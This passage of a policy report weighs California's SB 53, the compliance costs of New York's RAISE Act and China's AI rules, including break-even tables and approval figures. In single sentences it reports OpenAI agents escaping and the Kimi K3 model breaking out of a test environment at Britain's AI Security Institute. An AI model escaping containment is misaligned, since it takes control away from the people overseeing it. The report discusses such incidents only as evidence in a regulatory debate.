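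The competitiveness objection applies to SB 53 only if the law delays developers, and it is hard to find a step in it that does. A company can publish its report on release day, file its summaries while research continues, and report an incident after it happens. The remaining burden is staff time and legal exposure, which participants in the debate over New York's similar law have estimated. Only part of this burden is new for companies that already had frameworks.

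The more troubling half of this criticism is that the law does little for safety. In 2026 SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge, stop OpenAI's agents from escaping, or require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. A defender can reply that the law was never supposed to do everything, and that it costs so little that even a small benefit makes it worthwhile. That is a reasonable defense of keeping SB 53, but it does little to show that the law is sufficient.

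### "Disclosure without verification is too weak"

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Its main complaint is that nobody systematically checks whether companies do what their frameworks promise, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. It also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

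The expert report behind SB 53 supports the first complaint. The advocacy group quotes the report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary. The report's example is the tobacco industry, which distorted what the public knew. Ziosi and colleagues give the law more credit, describing it as a way for government bodies to verify what companies claim. But the law doesn't give any agency the right to inspect a laboratory or require an outside audit. A framework must describe how the company uses outside testers, but a company could meet that requirement by saying it rarely uses them.

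The OpenAI investigation is the critics' best evidence. The state alleges that even its subpoenas produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoenas struggled to find out what had happened, an office that receives short summaries from the same companies is unlikely to do better.

If a company's framework promises safeguards for a dangerous model, SB 53 requires the company to apply them. So the group goes too far when it claims that the law never requires a company to reduce a risk it has found. The claim is true only of risks that the framework doesn't promise to address, and the law allows those gaps because it sets no minimum standard for frameworks.

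A defender of light rules can answer that setting a minimum standard requires knowing what good practice is, and in 2025 nobody was sure. Published frameworks let regulators compare several approaches before making one compulsory. Audits are easier to add than a minimum standard, and Illinois added them in 2026 with the first law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An audit can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is much less certain that the tests can show that a model is safe, and *Position* argues that tests of a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governments now demand.

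No one has measured how much SB 53 reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and probably no one can measure it directly. If the chance of a $10 billion AI disaster were 1% a year, America would expect one a century. A law that halved the risk would make that one every two centuries, a difference nobody could detect in a few years of data. But even a small reduction could justify the law's cost. For each $1 million it costs a year, the law would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.01 percentage points, from 1% to 0.99%.

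That is a low bar, and SB 53 plausibly meets it, given how employees and lawyers can use the law. But the estimate depends on invented probabilities, and someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller will reach a different answer. Near misses would provide better evidence, since they are far more common than disasters, but under the present definition developers don't have to report most of them.

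## New York's RAISE Act: counting the cost, and whether it can be zero

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. The debates over the Californian bills mostly lacked estimates of what compliance costs, but the debate over the RAISE Act produced two. One comes from a critic of the bill and the other from a supporter of light rules. The supporter's estimate is at least 40 times as high, mainly because he counted more things.

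### Three versions of the Act

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She did so on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

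The bill had already changed before the vote. The table compares the March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the text the Senate passed in June and the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
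| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders under the Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Registration and fee | No | No | Yes |

Some summaries mix these versions up. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the law Hochul first signed included an audit and a whistleblower section, but the legislature had removed both before passing it, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported. This matters for the cost because an audit is one of the more expensive things a disclosure law can require.

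The final Act copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. It is stricter in a few places. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register, renew the registration at least every two years and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more. These developers pay the running costs of the state office that oversees the Act, and that office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

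A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without registering. The Act doesn't provide for any review of the model, so in practice registering is closer to filing a form and paying a bill than to getting a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

The office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services. It has opened its registration portal and set quarterly deadlines for the confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, according to National Law Review.

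### An estimate from chatbots

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (11 June 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first year would take the work of about half to one and a third full-time employees.

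At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000, and each later year would cost $56,000 to $320,000. Even $562,000 is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million.

Rinehart describes a bill with audits, whistleblower protection and fines of 5% and 15%. That matches the March text, so his figures probably concern that version rather than the bill the legislature passed or the final Act. They would include time spent helping an auditor and keeping test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, which the final Act doesn't require, and omit the registration and quarterly summaries it added. Complying with the final Act probably takes fewer hours, but nobody seems to have redone the estimate.

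The method is harder to defend than the result. Rinehart had tried it on three other rules a few months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers, then compared their estimates with official ones. The rule most like the RAISE Act was a proposed federal one that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials expected it to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

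Across all three rules, the chatbots mostly gave higher figures than the officials, and Rinehart took this as a sign that officials underestimate. But the chatbots could just as well be overestimating, since he had no record of the hours any company actually spent. The comparison for the federal rule also depends on dividing the official total among 15 companies. If the rule had covered only five, the official figure would have been 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer and far above the other two.

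The wide range of answers about the RAISE Act may only show that the chatbots differ, though he also treats it as evidence that the law's costs are unpredictable. Chatbots could give different estimates even if the law had a definite cost. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text.

In fairness, the usual method isn't good, since agencies often rely on one analyst's judgment. Rinehart cites a Government Accountability Office review of 200 official estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He calls all such figures "heroic" and offers the chatbots as a rough check, which seems about right. His estimate is also more believable because it goes against his argument that the RAISE Act is burdensome. It came to the work of roughly one employee at companies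 that employ thousands.

None of the figures in this debate comes from asking developers' compliance staff how long the work takes. A better estimate should soon be possible, because developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026 and their staff know how long a very similar set of documents took them.

The estimate of hours also leaves out the fee. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. MultiState expected the June bill to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. If five companies repaid the $10.4 million in equal shares, each would owe about $2.1 million, roughly four to ten times the estimated cost of the first year's paperwork. The actual fees could be lower, because some of the spending is for setting up the office, or higher if the office grows.

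### Counting the safety tests

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate on the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure.

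His final figure of 1% came from people at AI labs, who told him that most of the cost would be in complexity, staff and delay. On a $25 billion run, 1% is $250 million.

The training cost is the weakest number in this estimate. AI companies seldom publish what a single run costs, so Alexander's guess of $25 billion is hard to check. It is also about 250 times the cost of a run at the law's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts at roughly $100 million in 2023. If a run costs $1 billion, $25 million of tests would add 2.5% to it, which is 25 times Alexander's figure of 0.1%.

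The higher figure, $250 million, has the opposite error. If the laboratory staff were right that the burden is 1% of training costs, the burden for a $1 billion run would be $10 million, not $250 million. The higher figure is the product of two guesses, one about training costs and one about the percentage, and is only as reliable as they are. It is still useful as a deliberately high estimate because it comes from people who have seen the work and includes delay.

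The marginal cost of the RAISE Act is what a company spends only because of the Act, and neither $25 million nor $250 million measures that. Like SB 53, the Act lets the developer decide how many tests to run and which kinds. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) made a similar argument about the June version, which let companies choose whichever precautions interfered least with innovation. If a company already spends $22 million on tests and decides it needs to spend $25 million, its marginal testing cost is $3 million.

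### What the hours leave out

The laboratory staff's answer suggests that an hourly estimate can miss most of a rule's cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives an example from nuclear power, where quality-control rules add an estimated 23% to the cost of a plant's concrete and 41% to the cost of its steel. A count of only the hours engineers spent on forms would miss these costs. The RAISE Act sets no such standards for the product, so any large hidden costs would have to come from somewhere else.

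Delay is the most obvious candidate. If a new model would bring in $2 billion in its first year, a week's delay would cost about $38 million in sales, nearly 70 times the highest estimate for the first year's paperwork. Even a one-day delay would cost more than the paperwork, so whether the law takes 1,000 hours or 3,000 matters much less than whether it delays a release.

The final Act gives a company little reason to delay a model's release, because it can publish its report the same day, as under SB 53. The bill that passed in June was more likely to cause delay, because it banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. Hochul's amendment removed both provisions, which were probably the largest hidden cost in the bill. They were also the only part of it that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous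 model that its own framework allowed.

Legal risk has fallen but hasn't gone away. A company that committed ten violations could owe up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $28 million in total. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so companies can't assume the Act will go unenforced. The Act doesn't let private parties sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws alone. In suits under those laws, a company's published framework could help plaintiffs by giving them a written standard to hold the company to.

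A company may also become more cautious than the law requires, in ways that don't always improve safety. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so a cautious lawyer might advise the safety team to write fewer or blander assessments. The company must explain in its framework how it assesses this risk, which limits the damage, but a company determined to learn less about its own models probably still could.

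Other caution is the purpose of the law. If a company runs one more week of tests because it has to publish the results, the delay is a burden and the extra testing is a benefit. An honest calculation includes both. It's a mistake to count the delay and then say that the law doesn't improve safety.

Management attention is the hardest of these costs to estimate, because $200 an hour is far too little for some of the people involved. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. Over four years of full-time work, that is about $120,000 an hour. Ten hours of that time would cost more than twice as much as the first year of paperwork at Rinehart's upper figure. A sensible company won't ask its best researcher to fill in ownership forms, but someone senior has to decide what the company promises in its framework, and few people there understand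 the models well enough to do that.

The incident report due within 72 hours is short, so it takes little time from the engineers who understand the incident and are busy containing it. It needs a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and a note on whether the model was in internal use. The company can correct it later.

### When the rule would pay for itself

A rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe by the rule's yearly cost divided by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The table below assumes that five companies each train one large model a year.

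| What the cost includes | Yearly cost | Cut needed for a $1 billion loss | For a $10 billion loss | For a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork (Rinehart's upper figure) and the state office | $13.2 million | 1.3 points | 0.13 points | 0.0013 points |
| Safety tests at $25 million each | $125 million | 12.5 points | 1.25 points | 0.0125 points |
| Everything, at $250 million each | $1.25 billion | Impossible | 12.5 points | 0.125 points |

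A reduction of 0.125 percentage points would, for example, lower a risk of 1% a year to 0.875%. The entry marked "impossible" would require a reduction of 125 points, and no rule can cut a probability by more than 100.

That entry is a problem for defenders of light rules because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage. If Alexander's highest figure is right, preventing disasters of that size could never justify the rule, even if one were certain to happen every year and the rule stopped it every time. The rule would have to prevent something much worse. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to about 100,000 deaths. An engineered disease could plausibly kill that many people, but a hack of a power company probably couldn't.

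The required cut in risk also can't be larger than the risk itself. If the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1% a year, a rule that costs $1.25 billion must prevent one in eight of them to break even, which is a lot to expect from a law that mostly makes companies publish documents. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule costs more than it saves even if it removes the risk completely. If the rule costs only $13.2 million, it would need to prevent about one in 75 at that same 0.1% risk.

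People who disagree about the RAISE Act may therefore agree about the danger but not about the cost. Someone who thinks AI risk is fairly small can still support the Act if its cost is close to the first row. Someone who expects the cost in the third row can support it only if they believe that the risk is substantial and that the Act removes a good part of it. The third row includes delay and the first doesn't, so much of the disagreement is about whether the Act slows anyone's work. The final text suggests that it hardly will, which is a good reason to think the true marginal cost is much nearer the first row than the third.

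### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country should be willing to pay. He starts from the same $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he tried.

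Jones also compares the risk from AI with Covid. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, some 240 times the highest cost in the table. Jones reaches the one percent figure without placing any value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

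Jones's work undermines the idea that some millions of dollars, or even a billion, is obviously too much to spend on a danger of this kind, so an opponent of the RAISE Act has to argue that it doesn't work or that the danger isn't real. But his work doesn't show that the Act is worth $1.25 billion, or even $13 million. Jones is asking what it would be worth paying for measures that reduce the risk of human extinction, and a disclosure law might reduce it very little. His inputs are also uncertain, and he admitted to Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure.

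### Can the burden be zero?

Supporters of light rules sometimes come close to claiming that they cost nothing. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, said that it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies already do. The legislature makes a similar claim in the final Act's findings. Like SB 53, the Act lets companies reuse their system cards and, if the state agrees, their federal incident reports.

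Even a company that already does everything the Act requires would face some small costs. Its lawyers would still have to read the Act to confirm that it complies. It would also have to register, pay its share of the office's costs, send in its summaries and keep unredacted copies of what it publishes for five years.

The company also loses some of its freedom to change course. Suppose it runs a test that costs $4 million a year, and there is a 10% chance that the test will be useless by next year. The freedom to drop the test is worth about $400,000. A law that froze the company's framework would cost it that full amount. The RAISE Act costs companies little partly because, like SB 53, it lets them drop a test if they publish a justification. The company then faces only the cost of writing the justification and any criticism that follows.

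If the Act makes a company run a test it would otherwise have skipped, the company has all the same paperwork plus a $4 million bill. Most of the safety comes from cases like this. A rule with a marginal burden of exactly zero would make no company do anything it wasn't already going to do, and it is hard to see how such a rule could prevent a catastrophe. Even a rule that only gave the government better information would require someone to write that information down.

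The marginal burden of a useful rule is therefore always above zero. That isn't much of an argument against the RAISE Act, because it applies equally to laws against arson, and an objection that would defeat every law can't show that a particular one is bad. Salib complains that many objections to AI safety bills are like this. For example, any law contains some vague terms, and any fixed cost weighs more on a small company than on a large one.

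The net burden is what the rule costs a company minus what it saves the company. Suppose three states have similar laws, and complying with each would cost $300,000 a year on its own. If two-thirds of the work carries over from one state to the next, a company pays $300,000 for the first and $100,000 for each of the others, or $500,000 in all. A single law that replaced all three and cost $300,000 a year would have a net burden of minus $200,000.

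The duties in New York's law come on top of those in other laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that large developers will face overlapping requirements in New York, California and Illinois from January 2027. In this example, the RAISE Act largely duplicates SB 53, so the net burden for a company that already complies with SB 53 is small but above zero. States could reduce the overlap by sharing what companies send them. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that they could share the confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. Companies would save work only if the other states then stopped asking for their own copies.

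A careful company can also gain from a rule that stops its competitors from skipping tests, and this gain could easily be worth more than the cost of the paperwork. The RAISE Act provides only a little of this benefit because, like SB 53, it lets a careless company promise less.

Alexander suggests another saving, for the country as well as the company. Measures that stop a dangerous model from escaping a data center also make the model harder for Chinese spies to steal, so he thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would shrink the American lead or extend it. Preventing a single theft could be worth more than decades of compliance costs. But companies already have strong reasons to protect models that cost them a fortune, and the Act requires them only to describe their security and follow that description. The Act therefore helps if a company has been careless, but probably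 does little otherwise.

The compliance burden could also shrink as AI improves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will increasingly be able to run the tests, write the transparency reports and even correspond with regulators. It proposes that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This is quite plausible for paperwork, and frontier developers would benefit first, since they make the tools. Automation would reduce a company's legal risk less, because someone is still responsible for keeping the commitments in the documents. It would not shorten a delay required by law, such as a six-month ban on releasing a model.

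## China's own AI rules

The competitiveness objection works only if regulation delays China less than the United States, and people who make it often overlook China's own rules. A company must get a chatbot past China's internet regulator before offering it to the public there, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar requirement. In *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, the host of The Cognitive Revolution describes China's pre-release tests as stronger than any American requirement, though roughly on par with what leading American companies already do. Much of the Chinese testing, however, checks whether a model gives politically acceptable answers, which has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

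### How a chatbot gets approved

China's AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In March 2022 it introduced a rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts or videos each user sees, and set up a registry of these algorithms. After issuing rules on generative AI in July 2023, it adapted the registry for chatbots (Singer and Sheehan 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Carnegie Endowment).

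A developer assesses its service against a technical security standard and then files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Specialist CAC teams have audited companies' models, mainly to see how reliably the models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Developers also talk to regulators informally, so some of the review can happen before they file.

The CAC approved 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The final rules came out only in July 2023, so the monthly pace rose less than those totals suggest, from about 12 to about 20. The figures leave out applications that the CAC rejected or had not yet decided. They also don't measure how long companies waited, and Singer and Sheehan give no review times. The length of the wait matters to the objection because a six-month review would delay a company far more than a two-week one.

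Companies still have obligations after approval. Since September 2025, they have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and with hidden data in the file. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year's rules, reports that the main platforms complied. It also describes a rule that gives most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Separate guidance calls for AI companies to report immediately if, for example, grave violations of "core socialist values" occur five times within 24 hours.

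China's rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion, according to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026). The draft also required companies to assess a service's security at launch, when its technology changed significantly, and when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

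Officials enforce these rules. Mondaq reports that penalties have mostly been for unacceptable content and unregistered services. By June 2025, a campaign in Shanghai had led platforms to remove or block more than 820,000 pieces of illegal content and take down over 2,700 AI agents.

### Looser when behind, tighter when confident

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, the government spent heavily and regulated little. It then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. During the crackdown, Chinese firms dominated facial recognition, and many officials thought the country had largely caught up in AI. The government stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote its first rules on algorithms.

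ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China was behind in AI. China's economic growth had fallen to 3.1%, and new American export controls threatened its supply of chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China still took its usual strict approach in April 2023, when it published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars publicly suggested softer wording, Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, and the final rules three months later included many of the proposed changes. China also put off a comprehensive AI law.

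The fourth period began with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. The labelling rules followed in March. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors, and some of the company's staff handed in their passports. But the economy was still weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly 50% in a year, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict how far the tightening would go.

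Their explanation is that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. Four periods are not many to test a theory on, and in the first three, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. The 2023 retreat is the clearest case, because the draft and the final text are only three months apart.

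Chinese supporters of looser rules made an argument similar to Ted Cruz's. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan put it in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If Singer and Sheehan are right, the longer the American lead, the less willing Beijing would be to regulate. That weakens the safety case for extending the lead, though the regulation China would forgo might mostly restrict speech.

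### Which rules concern catastrophe?

A rule against discussing Tiananmen doesn't stop a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon. In *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staff writer Aqib Zakaria doubted that regulators check models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities. His colleague Irene Zhang agreed that the written rules don't require it, but thought the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was close enough to the companies to know what their models could do.

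Lily Ottinger, a third writer, had talked to researchers at Chinese AI companies. She got the impression that the companies would make models only as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power. If so, the gap in the written rules matters a great deal.

Three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026 that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers must improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from an agent's improper behavior. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the world's first.

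| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since March 2022 | Political control of what people see |
| Rules on generative AI | In force since 2023 | Political content, quality of training data |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Fake images, video and text |
| Rules on human-like services | In force since July 2026 | Content, emotional dependence, children |
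| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Loss of control, security |
| Safety standard for agents | In drafting | Loss of control |
| Export controls on AI | Draft; registration already compulsory | Leaked technology, cyberattacks |

The other commitments are voluntary or very general. Singer and Sheehan report that around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies made safety promises similar to the ones that companies from around the world had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a clause that supports AI development and stresses ethics and risk monitoring. China does not appear to have a binding equivalent of SB 53's safety frameworks, so American law, though thin, is probably ahead on this subject.

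### What have the rules cost?

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it would publish the model's weights later that month. Zakaria said that Americans had believed for months that they were pulling further ahead, and that K3 showed they were wrong. Rules on registration, content checks and labelling did not keep a Chinese company from building a model that worried its American competitors.

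K3 is weaker evidence about a rule against catastrophic risk, because hardly any such rule seems to have applied to it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says it was released without apparent close scrutiny. K3 later broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and researchers there said it lacked cybersecurity controls. We also can't know when Moonshot would have released K3 if it had faced no content rules, because every Chinese developer serving the domestic public goes through the same approval process, so there are no unaffected companies to compare Moonshot with.

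Companies did withdraw or scale back some products. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing a feature because of the rules on human-like services. This hurt the people who used those agents, but it did not reduce research on better models.

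Restrictions on hacking abilities are more relevant to frontier AI. In October, the government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Tencent then reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Also after the proposal, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

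It's hard to know how much of this the proposal caused. ChinaTalk had already described Qwen as a closed model in July and noted that Chinese developers were closing their models to make money. Tencent's chief AI scientist also said that models would soon be good enough at hacking to do harm, which is a reason for caution with or without a rule. Even if the proposal caused all three decisions, the companies still released their models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing hacking material from a model's training a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

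### Would Beijing lock up a dangerous model?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave early access only to selected organizations. Z.ai's cofounder predicted in June 2026 that China would have an equally capable model before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's writers then debated how Beijing would respond. The developer might publish the model, officials might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the state might keep the full version for itself.

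Three of the four writers put the chance of a staged release at 45% to 65% and the chance of a secret government model at 10% to 20%. Zhang put the chance of a secret model at 45%, pointing out that China had hidden whole weapons programs before and that a model is easier to hide than a factory. These are informed guesses, and they differ too much for anyone to plan around just one.

The government was already considering restrictions. In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including some not yet released (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). Officials also discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion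 purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China (Mint, *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*).

On 16 October the ministry published a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a license to export the core technology of a model that met any one of three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The largest Chinese models have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold, so a Chinese copy of SB 53 would not cover any Chinese model yet. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the parameter threshold.

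The draft leaves room for open models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it exempts technology that is already public, and the government promises easier procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licenses. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Ding and Anderson still described the export ban as a proposal in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared.

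A ministry spokesperson gave safety as the reason for export controls, citing the risk that criminals or hostile groups might attack infrastructure. Keeping valuable technology from foreigners is at least as plausible a motive. Chinese companies would lose some foreign customers, but the controls would do little to slow Chinese research because they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model or using it inside China.

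### What China's record says about American law

China requires approval before release and incident reports within hours, and its best companies still came close to the American frontier. AI regulation therefore doesn't always cripple an industry. The Chinese rules may still have slowed these companies, since good engineers and open publication may have made up for some of the lost time.

A skeptic can reply that the Chinese state waives its rules whenever they hurt industry. Its softening of the 2023 rules supports this. Western lawmakers also relax rules. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. But an American developer can't count on a legislature to do this within three months. China's progress under rules that officials can relax is therefore weak evidence of how an American approval requirement enforced by a court would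 affect progress.

China's government can impose rules quickly as well as waive them. The October registration duty even covered exports that were already under way. Companies and investors therefore have to guess what the government will want next, much as they had to guess how regulators would apply the GDPR.

The skeptic has the better argument about heavy rules. The comparison with China hardly matters for a light rule such as SB 53, which contains little that could delay a release.

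China's existing rules also give little reassurance about the effect of a new American law, because today's American lead already reflects any delay those rules cause. Suppose China's approval process makes every Chinese model a month late. If a new American law then delayed American developers by two weeks, the lead would shrink by two weeks unless China added a further delay of its own.

### Would China slow down too?

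In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that America should slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He noticed that people who relied on this argument tended to mention first that they weren't experts on China.

The official Chinese reaction seems to support them. When Dario Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson described it as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War script. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a later Global Times article, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

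But Amodei had combined his proposal with tighter chip controls and an attack on the Chinese Communist Party. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Matt Sheehan (2026) observe that the official responses were overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China and hardly addressed slowing down. Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had made similar calls in June and July, which drew no official statement. That may be because those calls didn't mention China, or because fewer people noticed them.

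Zhuang finds skepticism among Chinese technologists and policy experts about Amodei's motives and the feasibility of a slowdown, but no general rejection of the idea. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. How much they influence Xi Jinping is unknown.

Some supporters of American rules also claim that American restraint would strengthen people in China who favor safety rules. This makes sense, because a Chinese official who proposes an expensive safety rule presumably hears that America will race ahead, and an American rule would weaken that objection. Conversely, Transformer argues that American talk of a race has distorted the debate over AI governance in both countries and undermined cooperation.

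The best evidence for the claim is that Chinese institutions copy foreign practices. The Chinese companies' safety promises resembled those made in Seoul. The Ministry of Commerce said it had consulted international practice for its October draft, and the draft's computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order. Chinese companies also began weakening their models' hacking abilities after American companies restricted access to theirs.

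Copying a threshold doesn't amount to slowing down, though, and Beijing had its own reasons for each of these steps. Reuters' sources linked the ministry's meetings to worry about Mythos, and the minister of state security named Mythos when he called for stronger AI security. American capabilities and accidents seem to have influenced Beijing more than American restraint did. Biden's order was in force when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks still stalled. In July 2026 China set up its own international AI organization. Its 29 founding members don't include the United States, Britain or the EU, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). But China hasn't ruled out cooperating with Western governments on AI safety, having signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration with them.

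Nobody has tested what would happen if America adopted a binding limit on its own developers without new measures against China. If America waits for a safe lead first, it may never adopt one. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

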